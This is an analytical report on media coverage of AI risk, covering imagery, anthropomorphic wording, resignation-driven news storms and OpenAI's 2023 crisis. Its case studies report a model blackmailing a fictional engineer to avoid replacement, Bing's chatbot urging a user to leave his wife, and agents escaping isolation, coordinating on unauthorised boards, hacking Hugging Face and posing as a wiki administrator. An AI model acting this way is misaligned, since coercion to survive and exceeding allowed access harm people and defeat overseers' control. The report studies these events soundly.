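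The stock image market discourages variety. Many creators earn little per sale, so they have an incentive to copy images that already sell and label them with popular keywords. Search engines rank well-known images near the top, where busy editors find and reuse them. Image generators don't solve the problem, because developers trained them on the same pictures.

The Better Images of AI project tries to change what editors can find. In December 2021 it opened a free library of alternatives, and Dihal and Duarte's guide sets out four criteria for choosing a picture:

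- **Honesty:** it shows only what the technology can do.
- **Humanity:** it shows people making or using AI, and does not make AI look human.
- **Necessity:** the story needs a picture of AI at all. An article about farming software could simply show a farm.
- **Specificity:** it fits the type of AI in the story.

AI4Media, a European research network, added 14 images on human labour, power and the use of natural resources. The library is still small relative to the problem. Mustaklem found no image in it that suited a health care client, and Dihal and Duarte say they lack the funding to meet demand.

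The honesty criterion is hard to apply to catastrophic risk. Dihal and Duarte want pictures that don't extrapolate "into an unlikely future", but a story about extinction is about a possible future. An editor who applied the criterion strictly could use only portraits of the people giving the warning, or perhaps a picture of a data centre. The guide also describes AI as highly specialised, which was doubtful for chatbots in early 2023 and is wrong for the general-purpose systems of 2026. But its objection to humanoid robots still holds, since most of the systems people worry about are software without a body.

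### Two magazine covers

*TIME*'s June 2023 cover read "The End of Humanity: How Real Is the Risk?", with the letters "a" and "i" glowing in "humanity" and no robot pictured. Jacobs (2023), the magazine's editor-in-chief, writes that *TIME* had gathered a selection of voices on AI's potential risks by May. The issue went online days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

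The cover got a hostile reception on Twitter, according to TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring 'End of Humanity' Slammed as Fake News*. One user wrote "Tech doomers at it again." But *TIME* had not declared the end of humanity, because the second half of its title is a question. Freethink also published a criticism that quotes only the first half. These critics were unfair to *TIME*, but they showed that an editor who puts the catastrophe first in a title and the doubt after it should expect many readers to remember only the catastrophe.

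In early 2026, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* used a more clichéd image for its cover, titled "Deadly Intelligence": an AI-generated head, half human and half metal skull, with one blue eye and one glowing red sensor. In *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), researchers at HIIG, a Berlin internet institute, object that the face makes AI look like a being with a will of its own. They also complain that the article lumps together chatbots used in cyberattacks, drones over Ukraine, combat jets and Chinese robots.

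The critics of robot pictures make a stronger case against the pictures than against coverage of catastrophic AI risk. They want journalists to write more about automated lending and content moderation. Those topics are worth covering, but reporting on them doesn't settle whether people could lose control of more capable systems.

### How verbs imply intention

Some verbs make claims about a mind that a reporter can't check by reading a chatbot's output.

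| Word | What it implies about a person | What a reporter can observe |
|---|---|---|
| "wants" | A lasting desire that guides other choices | Text that states a desire, or repeated steps towards one result |
| "lied" | Saying something false, knowing it is false, in order to deceive | A false statement, sometimes alongside output that contains the correct answer |
| "refused" | Understanding a request and deciding against it | Text that declines, or a task left undone |

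Saying that a chatbot "lied" goes much further beyond what the reporter saw than saying it "refused". "Lied" implies an intent to deceive, but a chatbot that gets a date wrong may only have produced an error.

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured how human a sentence makes software sound. They hid the name of the software and had a language model estimate which pronoun belonged in the gap. The score is

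score = log(probability of a human pronoun, such as "she" / probability of a non-human one, such as "it")

If the model gives human pronouns a probability of 30 percent and non-human ones 10 percent, the score is log(3), or about 1.1. The average score in one random sample of sentences was −3.28, so "it" and similar words were typically about 27 times as likely as human pronouns.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to about 600,000 abstracts of research papers and to the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited those papers, up to 2023. The news articles made software sound more human than the papers did. In the news, the verbs "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool" were typical of sentences that made software sound human, while "use" and "build" were typical of the other sentences.

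The score measures wording rather than belief, so even a sentence saying that language models "don't actually think" scored high. The sample also consists of stories about research, so it offers little evidence about coverage of warnings or accidents. Ryazanov and colleagues found that, in AI news more broadly, phrases such as "AI said" became markedly more common after ChatGPT's release, even though the overall share of sentences about AI with human-like wording fell.

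Counting words can't show whether a particular description was wrong. That requires comparing the headline with the original event, as in the four cases below.

### Facebook's negotiating bots, 2017

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook published a paper on a laboratory experiment in which two programs bargained over a set of items. The programs first learned from transcripts of people negotiating, then practised by exchanging messages only with each other, earning points for good deals. Their messages drifted into a repetitive shorthand that people couldn't follow, which made the programs useless for negotiating with humans. The researchers stopped that run and started another that required the programs to use ordinary English.

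*The Atlantic* covered the paper the next day, but there was little reaction elsewhere. Pacheco's *Media Representation of Artificial Intelligence* analysed 17 English-language stories published between June and September and found that more than half had appeared on 31 July or 1 August, six weeks after the paper came out. "Shut down" recurred in the headlines, along with "creepy", "kill" and "pulls plug". *The Standard* used a still from a *Terminator* film.

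The headlines correctly said that the programs had developed their own wording and that the researchers had stopped them. Many also suggested that the researchers had acted out of fear. "Shut down" is accurate, but next to a picture of a killer robot it implies an emergency.

Pacheco concludes that mainstream outlets tend to sensationalise AI, but 17 stories about one event are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Pacheco also counts the BBC's headline "The 'creepy Facebook AI' story" as clickbait, while praising the article itself. The headline's quotation marks and the word "story" suggest that the BBC was not endorsing the claim.

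### Bing's chatbot, February 2023

The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose spent about two hours talking to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which was then open only to a limited group of testers. He deliberately probed its limits and asked it to describe its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of the part of the personality that people hide. The chatbot then produced messages about wanting to be free and alive, and later ones declaring love for Roose and urging him to leave his wife.

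The front-page headline was "Bing's Chatbot Drew Me In and Creeped Me Out", which accurately described how Roose felt. Microsoft's chief technology officer called the article one of the most-read in the newspaper's history, according to Freethink, though he gave no figures. The newspaper also published the transcript, at first under the headline "I want to be alive", a quote from the chatbot.

The quotation was also accurate, but the headline left out the question about a shadow self that prompted it. An actor who says "I want to be alive" on stage is not revealing his own wishes, and a chatbot asked to describe hidden desires is in a similar position. Roose made clear in his article that he had pushed the system and did not think it was sentient. The transcript let readers judge this for themselves, which most stories about chatbots do not do.

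The accurate part of the story was serious on its own. Microsoft had given testers a chatbot that could try to talk a user out of his marriage, and the company soon limited the length of conversations.

### The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic described this test in the Claude Opus 4 system card, a document in which the AI lab reports the model's tests and risks. The testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails showing that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

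The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 percent of runs in a version where the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the only choices were blackmail and accepting replacement. When the model had more options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

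The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". TechCrunch, a technology news site, wrote that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". Neither headline mentions that the company, the engineer and the affair were invented, and the present tense makes a result from one scenario sound like something the model does regularly. A reader could easily conclude that real engineers had received threats, or that 84 percent was the rate of blackmail in ordinary use.

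Anthropic itself used the word "blackmail", which is the ordinary name for a demand backed by a threat to reveal a secret, so the press did not exaggerate by using it. The phrase "resorts to" in the BBC's headline suggests that the model had few other choices. The article's opening sentence made clear that this was a test, but the headline did not. Adding "in fictional test" to the headline would have fixed most of the problem.

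### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

Unlike the others, the last case involved real harm. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

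A hypothetical headline such as "AI agents hack Hugging Face" would be accurate but would omit that OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks. Adding "to cheat on test" would claim too much, because METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

A headline can also present the company, rather than its software, as the actor. In November 2026 the *Los Angeles Times* wrote "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards". "Without safeguards" is stronger than the claim it summarises, which was that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. But readers learn from this headline who may be held responsible for the attack, which they would not learn from a headline about rogue agents.

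### Should reporters avoid human-like words?

Critics of human-like wording say that it leads some readers to trust AI too much and others to fear it too much. Cheng and colleagues add that it helps companies avoid responsibility by making the software seem to have acted alone. They would replace "the model struggles" with "the model's performance is poor". Freethink's critic thinks reporters should avoid "behaves" as well as "wants". An essay in The Conversation (2026) recommends verbs such as "process" and "calculate", and advises against making AI the subject of a sentence when it is really a tool.

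The best argument for human-like descriptions comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that it makes sense to describe something as having beliefs and desires if doing so lets us predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess program will do better by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by working through its code. On this view, "wants" can be the shortest correct description of goal-directed behaviour, whether or not the program feels anything.

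The critics' preferred verbs would not work for the Hugging Face case. "About 700 programs calculated outputs" is true, but it omits that the programs worked towards a common end, the fact a reader worried about loss of control most needs to know. Even people who study the problem find human-like words hard to avoid. Pacheco, who criticises journalists for personifying AI, writes that Facebook's programs "realized" that simpler English would save time.

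But Dennett's argument justifies "wants" only when the description predicts something beyond the sentence that prompted it. "The agents were trying to learn how the test was scored" makes sense of what hundreds of agents did over many steps. "Bing's chatbot wants to be alive" is based on one conversation about hidden desires and does little to predict what the chatbot would do in the next one. The blackmail test falls in between, because the model's threats were consistent with a goal of avoiding replacement, but the testers had told it to think about its goals and left it only one way to pursue them.

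A simpler solution to the concern about responsibility is to name the company. "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face" uses an active verb for the software and still makes clear who built and ran it.

Much of the dispute assumes that wording changes what readers think. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most participants read articles that described either language models or recommendation systems in human-like or plainer terms. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer one referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

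When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. After a single session reading unedited articles about the dangers of AI, a separate group of 97 people became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The articles' subject seems to have mattered more than how human they made the software sound.

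This is good evidence against the idea that every use of "thinks" or "decides" alarms the public. The evidence is weaker on catastrophic risk, because the result for fear of losing control was inconclusive among people who read about language models. The experiment also used neutral explanatory articles and measured only immediate reactions. It did not test whether readers would find the blackmail story less frightening if the headline said a model had "generated a coercive message".

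## How launches, announcements and resignations set off coverage

Editors usually want a new event before they run a story about AI, and AI companies supply many of those events. A company can brief reporters under an embargo, an agreement that nobody publishes before a set hour. It can also demonstrate a product on stage or publish a blog post or risk report that every newsroom can read at once. In each case, many reporters get the same facts and quotations with the same deadline, so they publish similar articles at about the same time. News agencies add to the similar coverage because hundreds of outlets can republish one agency report.

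Once enough people are reading about an event, reporters follow up by profiling the person at its centre, asking politicians to react and writing about why it is getting so much attention. A media storm is a sudden surge of such coverage that takes up a large part of the news for days or weeks. During a storm, a related event that would have got only a paragraph a month earlier may get its own article.

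The best evidence on how launches, announcements and resignations set off AI coverage comes from the six months after ChatGPT's release and from ten days in September 2026. Only the first period has a published timeline of coverage.

### ChatGPT's slow start in the news

More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. Online news coverage did not really pick up until January and February 2023, according to CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. The analysis, by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, used Media Cloud, a database of online news, and an archive of American television. Online coverage rose around the time that BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine and Google announced a competitor, Bard.

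In the same months, television stations began running stories about chatbots almost daily. Business channels covered ChatGPT more than cable news channels did, and CNBC covered it most. Within about six months of its release, ChatGPT was getting roughly as much attention as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when Bitcoin prices peaked.

The release of a free product that anyone could try seems to have prompted less coverage than announcements by large companies. This makes sense for business reporters, who could write about Microsoft challenging Google without deciding what a chatbot was good for. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told the Tow Center that AI coverage tends to follow what companies say the technology will do.

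The timeline shows only that the announcements and the rise in coverage coincided. More people were also using ChatGPT by then, and editors might have noticed it even if Microsoft had announced nothing. A researcher could test this by removing every article that mentions one of the three announcements and checking whether the number of remaining articles still rose in January.

The delay also affects counts that compare coverage before and after ChatGPT's release. Their "after" period begins with some fairly quiet weeks, so a monthly average understates how heavy the coverage had become by spring. The timeline counts stories about ChatGPT, not catastrophic risk, although one could lead to the other. For example, Microsoft's launch gave Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* access to the chatbot that told him it wanted to be alive.

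### Jacob Coxon's resignation, day by day

On Tuesday, 8 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to the technology blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), *The Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive interview-based story 18 minutes before his first X post.

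Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates this reply to the following day, but the timestamps encoded in X's post IDs place it only about 80 minutes after Coxon's first post. Reporters who wrote about the resignation the next morning could therefore draw on both statements.

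On Wednesday, 9 September, Stanciuc's article was online before 1 a.m. San Francisco time. It gave Hubinger's reply as much weight as the resignation. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), a version written for the Associated Press (AP), said only that two current employees had agreed with Coxon. It also left out the 10 percent figure. By early afternoon, the Minnesota public broadcaster MPR News had an AP report on its site, titled *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

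Axios published an interview with Coxon the same day. Its separate article on the probabilities that AI researchers give for catastrophe, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), said that Hubinger's support had made the warning "vastly more explosive". By then the story was no longer mainly about Coxon's job. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, and somebody created a Wikipedia article about Coxon.

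On Thursday, 10 September, *Fortune* published three pieces in less than eight hours. The first was Huamani's AP report. In the second, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why the posts had spread so far. In the third, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do. Two of the three were about the reaction as much as the resignation. The same day, The Information published *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, its second newsletter on the subject in two days.

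Within about 48 hours of the posts, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Coxon also spoke to *Wired*, *Time* and CBS News. He told CBS that a sufficiently advanced intelligence would be smart enough to kill people. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Gizmodo covered the interviews themselves in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, which reported that the posts had frightened the singer Sheryl Crow.

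On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob [Coxon] much more than I disagree with him." As paddo points out, the two men agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had said that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. A headline that quoted only the CNN remark would have left out their main disagreement.

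The following week, on 15 September, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published an attack on the coverage. On 17 September the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal was still introducing readers to the man who had prompted the coverage, in *Meet Jacob Coxon*. The newspaper also reported that two Google DeepMind researchers had quit with a similar warning.

### How large was it, and how long did it last?

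Journalists quoted view counts for Coxon's first post, which reached 115 million on Wednesday (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026) and more than 150 million on Thursday afternoon (Forlini). By Sunday morning, paddo counted 169 million. About two-thirds of the first five days' views came within roughly a day. Interest on X faded quickly, but news organisations kept publishing for at least nine days.

Huamani reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure is probably too high, because X can count several views by the same person. View counts also don't measure how much coverage newspapers and broadcasters gave the story. No one seems to have published a count of articles or airtime for that September, so calling it a media storm is a reasonable guess.

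The databases that the Tow Center used for ChatGPT would make such a count easy. "Coxon" is a much better search term than "existential risk", since few other people in the news have that name. A daily count of articles containing the name would show when coverage peaked and whether Amodei's interview revived it. The search would miss stories about extinction risk that the resignation prompted but that did not mention him, so the researcher would also need a broader search to see how far the surge spread.

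### Conflicting details

Reports that give Coxon's age agree that he was 27, but reports differ on how long he had worked at Anthropic. His first post said he had spent three years doing pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which a hurried reader could take to mean three years at each. *Fortune*'s headline on the AP report said he had quit over "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but the article correctly gave three years as the total for the two companies.

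Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for just four months and left two months short of the six that employees must stay before their shares vest. Other accounts, which paddo repeats, say he joined in July or stayed only six weeks. A July start would mean at most ten weeks at the company, not four months, but paddo gives both without noting the conflict. Four months is the best-supported figure, but it rests on Coxon's own word.

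Four months gave Coxon little time to judge whether a company cuts corners on safety, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would lead to this later. But his claim about what people in the industry believe draws on all three years, and Hubinger confirmed it for at least part of Anthropic.

Hubinger's estimate changed as other writers repeated it. He wrote "within the next decade", which most naturally means by 2036, but the summary at the top of paddo's post gives his estimate as over 10 percent "this decade", or by about 2030. Shortening the period from ten years to about four makes the danger much more urgent. The mistake is easy to make because Coxon's post did refer to the end of the decade.

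### Why this warning and not the earlier ones?

Other researchers had left AI labs with similar warnings and received far less attention. Lichtenberg compares Coxon with two of them.

| Resignation | Views of the announcement on X | Public opinion on data centres at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Hardly any tracked opposition |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Turning from an even split to majority opposition |
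| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 100 million within days | About 71 percent or more against a local one |

Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the public to listen. By September 2026, 77 percent of Americans in one poll were worried about rising electricity prices. This anger could explain why politicians of both parties reacted so quickly, since many already had voters complaining to them about AI. It is a less convincing explanation for the jump in attention, because opinion on data centres shifted over months and a person who objects to a higher electricity bill may not care about extinction.

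He also considers an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often too. A small accident, such as who shared a post first, can decide which of several similar warnings spreads widely. The theory applies equally to true and false claims, so if a cascade explains the size of the reaction, readers can't infer from that size whether Coxon was right.

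According to paddo, the decisive difference was that people still working at the labs confirmed what Coxon said. Employers had mostly stayed silent about earlier resignations. This time, two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Paddo's explanation is plausible, because newsrooms treat one former employee's opinion as an allegation and find it much safer to print when a senior manager agrees. But Hubinger replied so early that no one can tell from the view counts how far the posts would have spread without his reply.

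Coxon told *Wired* that it was "basically a question of timing", after a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed such an incident that summer, about a week apart. Moody (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt the day after the resignation, describes another incident that had become public only days before. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board and pretended to be its administrator.

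The incidents can't be the whole explanation either. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. They had more authority than Coxon, and their letter came soon after OpenAI's models had escaped. By Lichtenberg's account, the political response was nothing like as strong. The letter asked for policy tools, however, while Coxon's case let reporters write about a person who had given up his shares and quote his sentence about everyone dying.

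### When the launch announcement is the warning

AI labs also publish warnings about their own products, often on the day of release. A system card may contain many pages of test results, and reporters with a few hours to cover a launch will look for the result that is easiest to explain. A model threatening to expose an engineer's affair makes a better headline than a small improvement on a coding benchmark, and the BBC and TechCrunch both reported that result from the system card for Claude Opus 4. The safety findings then become the main story of the launch, whether or not the company intended it.

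An AI lab that runs more tests and publishes the results gives reporters more frightening material than one that keeps quiet, so a count of alarming launch stories by company would partly measure openness. A lab might publish less if it found this coverage damaging, or publish its most dramatic results first if it found the coverage useful.

Anthropic made the danger of its Mythos model part of the announcement in 2026, presenting the model as a matter of cybersecurity and controlling who could use it. *The Guardian* examined whether such warnings also work as marketing, according to a summary in Claw Times. An unnamed public relations professional told the newspaper that Anthropic had accidentally leaked its own source code one week and claimed "stewardship over cyber threats" the next. "Any other big tech firm would be ridiculed," the person said. Anthropic's head of media relations had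 meanwhile posted on LinkedIn to celebrate a *Time* cover and a *New Yorker* profile.

When a company says that a model is too dangerous for general use, most reporters can't try it and depend on the company for evidence of the danger. This is a better criticism than pointing to the publicity or the timing. Press officers are supposed to seek favourable publicity, such as a magazine cover, and getting it doesn't prove that a warning is false. The timing is also weak evidence, since a company is unlikely to prepare a major model release in a week to distract from a leak.

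Reporters can partly check a company's claims about a new model by asking whether outside evaluators had access and could publish without the company's approval. If the model finds security flaws, they can also ask the makers of the affected software whether the flaws were real and how serious they were. Both checks take longer than a launch-day deadline allows, so the follow-up article is often more informative than the first.

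### Publicity or real events?

Huamani mentions the suspicion that company warnings are marketing. Sceptics had a new reason to suspect this in September 2026, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing.

The marketing explanation fits the resignation badly. Coxon accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and said he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future products would also be an unlikely way to sell stock. Anthropic may still have benefited from the episode, which made its technology seem extraordinarily powerful, but that isn't evidence that the company planned it. The marketing explanation is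 stronger for Mythos, because Anthropic chose the timing, the wording and who got access.

Publicity can also come from a company's critics. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon belonged to an organised movement before he joined either lab, and that its members helped orchestrate the coverage. Goertzel has spent his career trying to build human-level AI, so he has a stake in the argument too. Some coordination clearly took place. Besides the *Journal* exclusive, three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of AI risk, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

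In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) calls this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. Lambert, an AI researcher who considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups of his plans and asked them to spread the word. He regards this as normal practice and thinks nobody involved expected the posts to spread so widely. His account is more persuasive. Advance planning explains how the story reached a national newspaper on the first evening, but it doesn't explain the 169 million views, since people who resign to make a point often plan their announcements and almost none reach that many.

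Publicity is difficult to separate from events because most AI incidents happen inside companies, where reporters can't see them. The agents on the German wiki were posing as its administrator on 26 May, but the public did not find out until September, and the coverage followed that disclosure. A comparison would therefore need to record when each incident happened, when it became public, how serious it was and who revealed it.

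If company publicity drives coverage, incidents that the labs announce themselves should get more attention than equally serious ones that outsiders uncover, and a well-prepared launch should get wide coverage even when nothing has gone wrong. If events drive coverage, the seriousness of an incident should predict how much coverage it gets, no matter who reveals it. Emails between reporters, press offices and advocacy groups would help explain individual cases by showing who approached whom and what they offered, but they rarely become public except through lawsuits and leaks.

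## Leadership crises and investigative reporting on AI labs

Lawsuits and leaks have exposed much of what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later. Readers can therefore check the first reports against internal documents and sworn testimony, which is rarely possible with stories about AI labs. The dismissal set off the year's largest burst of cable news coverage of OpenAI or Altman, according to the GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year*. GDELT counted mentions and did not examine how the coverage explained the dismissal, and nobody seems to have published a content analysis of the crisis. The evidence on the crisis, and on the investigations that followed up to November 2026, consists of individual articles, interviews and court records.

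### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement gave no examples, and it mentioned safety only in describing the job of Mira Murati, the technology chief replacing him. The Associated Press (2023) asked what the lack of candour was about and got no immediate answer. The statement also said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would stay, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) described a power struggle in its headline while the cause was still unclear.

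At 7.13 p.m. in California that evening, The Information published a briefing headlined "OpenAI Leaders Split on AI 'Safety' Before Ousting Altman", which said only that these divisions "could explain" the dismissal. By Saturday afternoon, Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, were already referring to a "leading theory". They also reported a comparison with Apple's loss of Steve Jobs in 1985, which flatters Altman because most people remember Jobs as the founder whose board made a terrible mistake.

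The safety explanation gained support when *The Atlantic* published a report by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that the report "strongly supports the theory" of a deep disagreement between people who wanted to sell AI quickly and people who wanted to develop it cautiously.

By Monday, OpenAI had another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. PR Daily's *Lessons from OpenAI’s botched Friday news dump* still attributed the decision partly to "still-vague AI governance concerns". Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had removed Altman, sided with the employees, and Altman was back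 by Wednesday.

That same day, Reuters published the most dramatic version of the safety explanation. Citing two unnamed people, it reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and an unnamed person told The Verge that the board never received one.

After Altman had won, coverage turned to the personalities involved. One article that Thursday was headlined *‘Huge egos are in play’* (2023), and a week later CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) compared the events to an episode of the television satire *Silicon Valley*. The theory that Altman was dismissed over safety survived in simplified form. TIME for Kids' *Tech Industry Shake-Up* said that the dismissal "was over a debate about how to safely build artificial intelligence", though a few sentences later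 it said that the directors "may have" acted because of AI's risks. It gave misinformation as its example of those risks, so a theory that had begun with fears about very powerful AI now seemed to concern a near-term harm.

### What testimony confirmed and corrected

Within three weeks of Altman's dismissal, *The Washington Post* reported that senior employees' complaints about his behaviour had been a major factor. Much stronger evidence came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo, and that one or more of them had asked him to collect supporting screenshots. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever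 had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

At the trial in May 2026, jurors watched recorded testimony from Murati. She said that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Former directors described him as resisting the board's oversight. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported.

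The testimony fits the board's own vague sentence better than it fits any explanation reporters found in the first week, but it doesn't make safety irrelevant. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Directors who think a technology could be catastrophic and can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about it have a safety problem, even if no particular model has frightened them. The directors seem to have been worried about both safety and trust, which the early reports tended to present as competing explanations.

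Reporters made new mistakes even when they had sworn testimony to work from. Bloomberg Government wrote that Murati had recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives, but she had said this about Altman.

### Who held power, and whether the models were safe

Coverage that framed the crisis as corporate drama still showed that OpenAI's nonprofit board might not be able to stop the company from building something dangerous, whatever its reasons for dismissing Altman. The board had the formal power to overrule commercial interests, and its independent directors held no shares in the company, but employees and Microsoft reversed its decision within a week.

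The same coverage included very little about the danger itself. Updates from Friday to Wednesday reported who was threatening to resign, but not what OpenAI's newest models could do, how the company tested them or which safety procedures the directors felt misled about. Coverage of the trial kept the same frame. According to *Fortune* (2026), one of the exhibits that inspired the most jokes was a text exchange from the crisis in which Altman asked whether things were "directionally good or bad" and Murati answered, "Sam this is very bad."

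### Vox and the exit agreements

In May 2024, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Piper, a reporter at Vox, noted that the resignations of Sutskever and Jan Leike soon overshadowed the launch. They had led the superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. *Fortune* (2024) then reported that the team, which OpenAI was disbanding, had never received the 20 percent of computing power that the company had promised it. A reporter can check whether a company kept such a promise without deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

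Kelsey Piper investigated what OpenAI required departing employees to sign. According to *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, McKenzie's interview with her, OpenAI told them it would cancel their vested equity (shares they had already earned) unless they agreed never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Some stood to lose millions of dollars.

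Piper had heard rumours about this for years and confirmed them by reading emails between former employees and OpenAI's human resources staff. The most useful emails came from people who had turned down the company's suggestions to talk by phone and insisted on written answers. One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign the agreement. Before publishing, Piper told OpenAI what she planned to report and asked to see the agreement, but got no reply.

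After the first story, Altman said on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Four days later, Piper published a second story based on leaked documents. Business Insider reported that these included papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, for the holding company that managed the equity.

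Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". They show that he signed papers that included a power to take back equity, but executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. His signature is better evidence that he was responsible than that he was lying. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge". By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, as *Fortune* (2025) pointed out.

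OpenAI backed down within a week of the first story. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork, and released most of them from their existing agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee stayed in force. Few articles about an AI lab have had such a clear effect. The change allowed some of the people best placed to judge whether OpenAI was neglecting safety to criticise it publicly.

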